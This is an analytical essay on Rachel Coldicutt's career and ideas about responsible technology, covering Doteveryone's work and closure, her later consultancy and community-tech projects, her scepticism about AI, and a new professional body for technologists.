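Coldicutt thought Google should have signed up to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals for 2030 that the UN's member states adopted in 2015. She called them the closest thing to "a definition of things that are good for everyone". They are more specific than "socially beneficial", and some of their targets name a group that should benefit. One calls for the incomes of the poorest 40% of a country's people to grow faster than the national average.

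The UN Sustainable Development Goals do not settle conflicts between groups. For example, a haulage company might want to replace its drivers with self-driving lorries. If the lorries crash less often, the company can cite the target of halving road deaths, while its drivers can cite the goal of decent work for all. A village on the route may object to the extra traffic, and the company will point to the goal on industry and infrastructure. Each side can cite a goal, and the list does not rank them. Governments also wrote the goals for governments, which can tax the haulage company and retrain its drivers, but a product team can't do either.

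Coldicutt came closer to a usable test in *Start with values*, a January 2019 Doteveryone post that introduced part of TechTransformed. She still thought that the UN goals covered most things that were good for everyone, but added that "nearly everything else creates winners and losers". She therefore argued that teams should say what they value and whether they value shareholders, staff or customers most. If they chose customers, they should say whether they meant the most vulnerable or the most profitable. They should also ask whom they would be comfortable disadvantaging when they had to compromise.

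Such a list shows the company's choice but doesn't make it fair. The company decides who loses, and Coldicutt gave those people no part in the exercise. A firm could honestly answer that it puts its most profitable customers first, and then change nothing. But a board that has written this down will find it harder to claim later that it meant well by everyone.

Her own organisation did not meet the June standard either. A month earlier, she had told the Lords committee that Doteveryone thought of responsible technology as "that which is good for everyone", a definition that does not specify anyone in particular. Of her five draft principles, the one on vulnerability and inequality comes closest to identifying who might be harmed.

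Google was also paying Doteveryone at the time, or had been very recently. Doteveryone (2017) had named it as a primary partner in late November, a little under seven months before the post. Coldicutt should have mentioned the connection but did not. Still, a chief executive anxious to please a sponsor would be unlikely to criticise its new principles within days of their release, so the post is some evidence that she was not writing to suit Google.

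### Who makes the decisions

In Doteveryone's *Ethics won't make software engineering better* (November 2018), Coldicutt argued that teaching ethics in computer science degrees would not change the industry by itself. She agreed with the many people at the time who thought these degrees should include ethics, and Doteveryone was helping a British university to base its ethics module on the three Cs.

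An engineer who has taken the module may well recognise an ethical problem, but what happens next depends on who has the authority to act on it and whether colleagues respect a non-technical reason for doing so. "It's not just who's in the team that counts; it's who makes the decisions," Coldicutt wrote. She also thought computing tended to expect people to behave predictably, and compared this with the economic models that the behavioural economist Richard Thaler criticised for replacing real people with rational ones. Her "more radical proposal" was to train arts and social science graduates in product design, so that people who already thought about human behaviour could make more of the decisions.

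A social scientist in charge of a product still has to meet the company's targets for revenue and growth. Coldicutt said that companies should stop treating steep growth as an end in itself, but hiring different graduates would not make them stop.

The other difficulty is the reliance on experts. Berjon compares technology ethics with an older technocratic movement whose members believed that experts could run society well if they had the right skills and values. He thinks powerful people, however good their intentions, make bad decisions because they hear too little from the people they affect. If he is right, a team of sociologists might know more about users than a team of engineers, but could go wrong in much the same way because users would still have no say.

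Coldicutt had partly answered this point a month earlier in Doteveryone's *A new social infrastructure for an algorithmic world* (2018). She wanted data and its effects to be visible enough for people outside technology, including charities and community groups, to help shape it "and not simply respond after the fact". She also wanted investment in new public amenities, at a time when libraries, post offices and pubs were closing. This would widen the discussion well beyond the product team, but people who can see how a system works may still be unable to stop it.

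In her November post, she also predicted that within a few years automation would allow social scientists to become the most important people on most product teams. She expected tools such as TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning software, and Glitch, a site where people built web applications together, to let more non-specialists make technology. She thought computer science would remain hard but become rarer and more specialised, and that knowing what to do with technology would then be worth at least as much as knowing how to make it.

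She was right about the automation. In 2026 AI systems write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and someone who has never programmed can get a working application by describing it. These systems are mostly language models, which she did not mention. But engineers at those companies still largely direct the AI and review its work, and their authority has not passed to sociologists. She predicted only that this change would become possible, which is difficult to disprove. The outcome supports her main argument better than her forecast, since a new tool does not by itself change who is in charge.

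She also saw a risk that power would be concentrated in "a few productised methodologies", meaning that many people would build things in the few ways that ready-made tools allowed. That worry is still relevant, because a small number of companies supply the strongest AI models. By April 2026, Coldicutt was writing about "resisting deskilling" in her newsletter, *Just enough Internet*.

### Just enough internet

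In *Better than ethics*, her last talk as chief executive, Coldicutt (2019) turned against the sort of standard she had once asked for. She gave the talk in Bradford on 27 November 2019, her second-to-last day in the job. Doteveryone had been collecting ethical codes for technology for a couple of years, and the list was now 27 pages long. She said that none of the codes had "really caught on or changed the world".

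Coldicutt saw little need for most codes of ethics, because people outside the industry already broadly agreed on what was good, and she again cited human rights and the UN goals. She suspected that many companies wrote codes as "a way of defining the bottom of the barrel", to agree on the lowest standard they could credibly set. She had based her own minimum standard on "Do No Harm" in 2017, but she now wanted to "get past" it.

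She called this a suspicion and did not name a company that had written a code for that reason. Twenty-seven pages of codes could equally come from well-meaning people who had not read each other's work. A minimum standard is also not bad in itself. Building regulations are a minimum standard, and they stop houses falling down because builders do not write their own and an inspector checks the work.

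Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses codes cynically, talking about ethics to improve its image, reassure its staff and avoid regulation. Berjon thinks the sincere version, which he calls "ethicswishing", does more damage. It is the belief that people who are committed to being ethical, and who understand technology, can therefore build technology that is good for society. Coldicutt aimed her talk mainly at the cynics, but her 2017 post, which included draft values and half-jokingly promised "stickers and a hashtag", is closer to ethicswishing.

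They also disagree about what to do. Berjon wants checks on power, whether from competition, regulation or some other form of collective government. Coldicutt said Doteveryone had already spent four years on the system and its methods, and she had come to think these would achieve little without "a compelling vision". Berjon is more persuasive about how to restrain a company that doesn't want to change, but a vision is more useful to people who do want to change and have copied Silicon Valley because they had no other model.

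She also changed her mind about the public. In October 2017 she had given a talk called "Are you good at the internet?" at TEDxBrum. The University of Birmingham's *Lisa Bortolotti to speak at TEDxBrum* (2017) dates the conference to 15 October. In February 2018 she said in The Independent that education would be needed to build people's digital understanding, and in the New Statesman she wrote that "being able to cope" mattered, not being able to code. She proposed public information campaigns in HuffPost.

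In May 2018 Coldicutt told a House of Lords committee about a chart of the online advertising industry, with 300 squares and arrows going everywhere, and said nobody could be expected to understand it. She argued that people needed only a rough idea of what happened to their data and somewhere to turn for help. When another witness, Julian Coles, suggested that companies should explain their algorithms at the click of a button, she replied that hardly anyone would look. She said the explanation would "cover the company" without informing anyone who needed it. By October 2018 she was complaining that society expected people to cope with technology alone.

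In Bradford she went further and said that some of Doteveryone's work on measuring digital understanding "might have slightly missed the point". She argued that no one could understand the whole digital world in 2019, and that making individuals responsible for understanding it was "an act of confusion and disempowerment". People might be entitled to an explanation of an automated decision under European data protection law, but that didn't mean they had time to read it. She also thought companies profited from the confusion.

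Public understanding can still be useful. If a computer rejects a tenant's application, she needs to know that a computer was involved and that she can challenge the decision, even if she does not need to know how the model works. Coldicutt accepted this in 2018, when she asked for a rough understanding and a place to complain. Her later objection is stronger against treating knowledge as the main protection than against teaching people at all.

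Coldicutt wanted "just enough internet" instead of more codes and more explanations. She had tried out the phrase in a talk on public services, which Doteveryone published that October as *Just enough Internet* (2019). It included a story from her time at the BBC in the early 2000s, when staff judged parts of the website by page views. A colleague put webcams on as many pages as possible, and the pages reloaded every five seconds, adding to the count each time. One camera, in a supposedly haunted house, mostly showed a black square, but the numbers kept rising and the BBC recommissioned it for several years.

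She argued that public services did not have to make a profit and should stop imitating companies that did. They should collect only the data they needed at the time, automate with care "and sometimes not at all", and consider the wider social effects. Before adding even one field to a form, they should ask whether it would do enough good to justify its effect on the planet. In Bradford she extended the idea to everyone, calling for just enough data, automation, hardware and time on the phone. She no longer thought it was enough to aim for "humane" technology, because there was "no point in putting ourselves first if we have nowhere to exist".

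Some of her evidence on waste was weak. She cited Meeker's forecast that only 16% of the world's data would be structured enough to be useful by 2020, and concluded that the other 84% was unused. But people constantly use photographs, recordings and ordinary text, which are all unstructured. Her estimate that the industry would produce 3.0–3.6% of global carbon emissions by 2020 came from published research by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, and is a better reason for restraint.

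"Just enough" also raises her own question from 2018: enough for whom? Suppose a council wants to enrol children for free school meals automatically. It would have to match school records with parents' benefit records, which means more data sharing and more automation. If it relies on application forms instead, it shares less data, but some children miss out because nobody filled in the form. The council could defend either approach as just enough. Her test does at least require the council to show that the matching is worth it, which it probably could in this case.

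A company that earns more the longer people stay on their phones has no such reason to hold back. Coldicutt suggested that public services could lead and that "perhaps in time technology businesses might catch up", but did not say what would make them do so. At the end of the Bradford talk she asked anyone with some power, as a citizen, consumer or designer, to choose just enough internet when they could. A designer may have some room to do that. For everyone else, her request adds another decision about technology, though she had said a few minutes earlier that people already had too many to make.

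## Departure, closure and Careful Industries

In July 2019, Coldicutt announced that she would leave at the end of the year "to make space for a new person". In her post for Doteveryone, she wrote that its vision was now established and respected, and that the next chief executive would need to spread responsible technology more widely among businesses, governments and civil society. The job had also left her little time for anything else.

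She was considering hands-on work with a new regulator, advisory roles, "or perhaps something more political" next. She was also working on a book about how automation and responsibility for the climate would determine whether gender equality succeeded or failed. She asked who should care for people and the planet if that was the only good work left, and what that work was worth.

The book does not seem to have appeared. Her biography for a 2026 talk, published by the conference organiser Nexer Digital, mentions her jobs, board roles and OBE but no book. She did return to the subject in "Sunshine Machines", an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation on a feminist future of digital care. She listed the essay in *2022* (2022), a review of that year by her later organisation, Careful Trouble.

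Doteveryone hoped to confirm a successor to Coldicutt by the end of September 2019. She left on 28 November, the day after her Bradford talk, although some accounts date her departure to 2020. In May 2020 the charity still had only an interim chief executive, Catherine Miller, who had co-written many of its reports. Doteveryone did not explain in its closing statements what came of the recruitment.

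According to Creative PEC, Coldicutt was a non-executive director of the regulator Ofcom from 2020 to 2023, while the government was preparing to give it responsibility for online safety. She received an OBE in the 2020 New Year Honours. Her biographies date it to 2019, probably because the government publishes the list at the end of December.

### Why Doteveryone closed

On 28 May 2020 Doteveryone announced that it was ending its work (Doteveryone, *Five years fighting for better tech, for everyone*, 2020). The main reason it gave was that the debate it had started was now mainstream and many other organisations were working on the effects of technology.

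Doteveryone acknowledged that bringing the debate into the mainstream was not the same as improving technology. In its closing report, Miller and Hannah Kitcher noted that 58% of the public thought the technology sector had too little regulation. Miller said there was "still a lot of work to do".

Laura James, who had worked with Doteveryone for four and a half years, gave a similar account in her blog, *Weeknotes* (2020). She wrote that the team had often said it would close when its job was done, and conceded that the job might not be "completely done". But she quoted Martha Lane Fox, who said that "a small, independent charity hustling for funding" could never have continued the work as larger organisations could.

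Lane Fox's remark implies that money was part of the explanation, because it limited how far the charity could take its work. The accounts are consistent with that, as Doteveryone spent about £350,000 more than it received in the year to March 2020, which few charities of its size could do for long. But a deficit does not show that the money had run out, since trustees may choose to spend reserves on finishing projects.

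There is less evidence that the pandemic caused the closure. In the closing report, Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said Covid-19 made the work matter more than ever because governments were making rapid decisions about technology and health. Neither Doteveryone nor James gave the pandemic as a reason for closing or mentioned the search for a chief executive.

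The Ada Lovelace Institute took over Doteveryone's research and promised to maintain its website and continue *People, Power and Technology*, its series of public surveys. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit company co-founded by Tim Berners-Lee, took over TechTransformed. In a post on the day of the closure, the Open Data Institute (2020) said it would combine consequence scanning with its own tools, such as its Data Ethics Canvas, and train staff to run workshops for organisations that wanted to use it.

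Neither institute committed to campaigning for the Office for Responsible Technology. A proposal for a new public body needs someone to keep arguing for it, whereas a report can be kept in an archive and a workshop can be taught by a trainer.

Consequence scanning had at least one large user by then. The closing report listed Salesforce, the business software company, as having adopted the TechTransformed practices, but did not identify a product that changed as a result. Coldicutt was still drawing on the method in 2026, when she illustrated an essay with two of its prompts, one about what a product would mean if everyone in the world used it.

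### From charity to consultancy

Coldicutt's next organisation was Careful Industries, a research consultancy. *Careful Industries*, its entry in the Motherbase business directory, gives 2019 as the founding year, so she may have set it up before she left Doteveryone. The consultancy grew from one person, Coldicutt, to six during 2021, and she called 2022 its first fully operational year. She ran it alongside a social enterprise, Promising Trouble, and called the two together Careful Trouble.

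Careful Industries earned its money from client projects. The clients that Careful Trouble named in 2022 included the Wellcome Trust, Open Society Foundations, Genomics England and a programme working with the Foreign Office. None was a large technology company, whereas Google, BT and Sage had all helped fund Doteveryone. Coldicutt wrote that the company could not often share its work publicly, so the list may be incomplete.

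Much of the work used a method the company called relational foresight. Foresight is the practice of studying the present to work out what might happen next and to influence it. In *The Civil Society Foresight Observatory Discovery Report* (2021), Careful Industries argued that boardrooms usually commission foresight and consultants deliver it, so it tends to reinforce existing power. The company was itself a consultancy, but it wanted to involve people whose knowledge came from their own lives or practical work.

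A conventional forecast of home care in 2036, for example, might start with the number of people over 80 and the price of monitoring equipment. Relational foresight would also involve a care worker who knows why visits run late, and a woman who looks after her father and doesn't want a camera in his bedroom. The researchers would describe several futures and how they relate to each other, without trying to make the participants agree on one.

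The company tried this in its Civil Society Foresight Observatory, which began with seed money from the National Lottery Community Fund. It recruited "Foresight Observers" from charities and community groups to work with experienced practitioners, and planned to map their ideas alongside recent forecasts from government agencies and consultancies. The final report, *Belonging, Care and Repair*, came out in spring 2022 and described three plausible futures for 2036, centred on repair between generations, care for the climate, and spiritual development. Coldicutt said the aim was to show that civil society should help shape the future, not only "tidy up when things go wrong".

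Several plausible futures are harder to test than a single forecast, and a funder who reads all three still has to decide which to pay for. Policymakers may also ignore the results, even when the workshop is more inclusive. In another project that year, for Open Society Foundations, Careful Industries found plenty of foresight in the digital rights movement, but policymakers often ignored it.

A project on Web3, a general name for online services built on blockchains, was more directly connected to government. The Frontier Tech Hub, which works with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, wanted to know what role Web3 might play in humanitarian aid and development. Careful Industries and two partner organisations researched existing uses, explored future ones and designed a model for governing the technology before it came into wide use. The model drew partly on the CARE principles,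 which concern Indigenous peoples' control of data about themselves. The partners recommended setting up test environments, modelling risk and feasibility, establishing standards and studying the global impact. The project was in effect consequence scanning for a government programme, done early enough for officials to decide against the technology.

In a third project, Coldicutt worked with Ipsos and Perspective Economics to study "safety tech", products meant to make online services safer, for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. She brought together experts in the field, but as a consultant she did not have the final say, and her recommendations "didn't make it into the final draft". She later published some of her thoughts in a blog post.

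The same department had helped fund Doteveryone's 2019 survey of technology workers, but Doteveryone wrote that report and published it under its own name. A grant can influence which subjects a charity studies, but the charity normally publishes its own conclusions. A client that commissions research can usually decide what goes into the report and whether to publish it.

The two also answer to different people. Doteveryone's trustees had a legal duty to pursue its charitable purposes, and it filed accounts with the Charity Commission, so anyone can look up its deficits. Its annual review listed what each major funder gave. Careful Industries answers to its clients and to Coldicutt, and its 2022 review listed clients but not what they paid. She has more freedom to speak for herself there, because she does not need trustees' approval for an opinion in her newsletter and charity law does not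 stop her company from taking sides in party politics. But she has to find the money for anything no client wants, as she did for the last stage of the Foresight Observatory.

### Promising Trouble

Promising Trouble was meant to do work that clients rarely commission. Its main subject was community technology, which Coldicutt (2021) defined in *What is community hardware and software?* as technology that communities own or manage and that supports their values and ways of working. For example, a community pub might build its own booking system, then let other pubs reuse it.

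The charitable trust Power to Change paid for the research and began a two-year partnership in 2022. In *The Case for Community Tech Summary* that September, Dent and Coldicutt (2022) presented community technology as a model for a more maintainable and climate-friendly industry. Their examples of innovation came from skate parks, community radio stations, energy companies and social care collectives. The research was qualitative, so it provides stronger evidence that such technology exists and is useful to its owners than that it could replace commercial services.

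Cassie Robinson, another former Doteveryone team member, designed the funding round that followed for "Makers and Maintainers". Unusually, it supported the upkeep and repair of existing systems. Doteveryone had asked companies to plan for maintenance, and Promising Trouble could now offer small organisations money for maintenance work.

Promising Trouble also worked on getting people online, work that Doteveryone had handed to the Tech Partnership in 2017. In Lambeth, south London, it studied the legal and regulatory obstacles to cheap broadband in social housing, and by the end of 2022 it was preparing a pilot. Coldicutt has since joined a sub-committee of the government's Digital Inclusion Action Committee.

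In December 2024 Promising Trouble had a newly recruited board and was still looking for a treasurer, according to Careful Industries' *Noticings 11* (2024). By 6 February 2025 it had closed. Its farewell newsletter, *Next Steps for Community Tech* (2025), gave no reason. Matt Dowse, a researcher at the University of Bristol, took over its network of community technologists. Coldicutt's team kept only the Careful Industries name and planned to focus on innovation, consultancy and training in AI.

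### Her views on AI

Careful Industries describes its mission as making technology work for "8 billion people, not 8 billionaires". *Tech for Today* (February 2024), a policy report that Coldicutt drafted with Tom McGrath, used a milder version, "not just 8 billionaires". She had dropped the "just" by November, when she used the slogan as the title of an issue of her newsletter.

The slogan partly answers the question she asked Google in 2018 about who technology should benefit. It identifies eight people who could lose something without hardship. But most disputes about technology are among everyone else, such as between a tenant who wants a faster decision on her housing application and the council worker whose job the software would replace.

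Coldicutt is sceptical about how quickly AI will spread at work. In a December 2024 essay, "FOMO is not a strategy", which the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, she argued that most employees have little reason to automate so much of their work that they put their jobs at risk, or to take on more responsibility without more pay. She called such disincentives "natural rate limiters" on adoption. This explains well why staff might ignore a new tool, but it applies less well when managers can automate a task without the staff's help.

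In June 2026, Coldicutt (2026) went further, arguing in *Forms don't love you back* that AI would make people fill in more forms, although many would not look like forms. A chatbot may ask questions in a friendly way, but the database behind it still needs particular answers, and someone whose life does not fit them may get nothing. Verifying her identity with Companies House had taken her two hours and several attempts, and the people she contacted for help assumed the mistake was hers.

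Coldicutt had previously thought that better social infrastructure could help people keep up with digital change. She now wrote, "I think it's technology development that needs to slow down." She also expected the AI bubble to burst or deflate, and saw no economic sense in the race between the industry's leaders. She gave no figures for their costs or revenue, and did not say who should slow development. She seemed to rely mainly on people getting tired of digital services and choosing other things.

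Her essay contains a good argument against her own conclusion. Coldicutt has a stutter, and she described email and online services as a godsend because they spared her from saying her name on the telephone. Slower development would also delay the next invention of that kind. The Adam Smith Institute's paper on permissionless innovation makes the general case for allowing such experiments. Coldicutt would presumably reply that she wants forms to exist alongside people who can help, and that companies tend to remove the people once the forms work.

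Her company also benefits from the interest in AI that she finds excessive. In early 2025 it was selling introductory courses for people who felt overwhelmed by AI. The courses covered AI's environmental and social effects as well as how the systems work, so a client could reasonably decide to use AI less after taking one.

### The Society for Hopeful Technologists

In 2017 Coldicutt imagined that a union or professional body might grow out of shared values in the industry. She returned to the idea in February 2025, when she suggested in her newsletter that progressive technologists in Britain might need a union, and hundreds of people emailed her. In *Help Design the Society for Hopeful Technologists*, Coldicutt (2025) explained that she then found an existing union for technology workers and joined it. She still saw room for a professional body that would speak for people who make technology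 and dislike how the largest platforms make money.

She invited readers to complete a survey on what the group should do, and 522 UK technologists responded that April and May. In the Society for Hopeful Technologists' *Survey Results* (2025), she reported that 90% thought such a group was needed, 75% said the industry's leading voices did not reflect their ambitions and concerns, and only 15% felt "unequivocally" able to raise concerns about the effects of technology.

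The respondents had chosen to take part and worked disproportionately in government, charities, health and education, as Coldicutt acknowledged. The results are a reasonable guide to what potential members wanted, but not to what British technology workers think. Doteveryone's larger 2019 survey had given a more hopeful picture of what happened when workers spoke up.

Later sources give a higher figure than the 75% in the results Coldicutt published in July 2025. Co-operatives UK's *Society for Hopeful Technologists*, a membership listing, states that 98% of UK tech workers do not feel represented by the industry's leading voices, and the description of her 2026 talk gives the same number. The 98% may come from a different way of counting the answers, but even then it should not be applied to all UK tech workers.

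Coldicutt and other volunteers met in August 2025 to plan the Society for Hopeful Technologists, which had a draft charter and its first events by October. Co-operatives UK now lists it as having more than 800 members.

If members funded the society, it would not depend on corporate donors or consultancy clients. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay a regular subscription and 50% said maybe. While 27% opposed corporate funding, 47% would accept it depending on the company.
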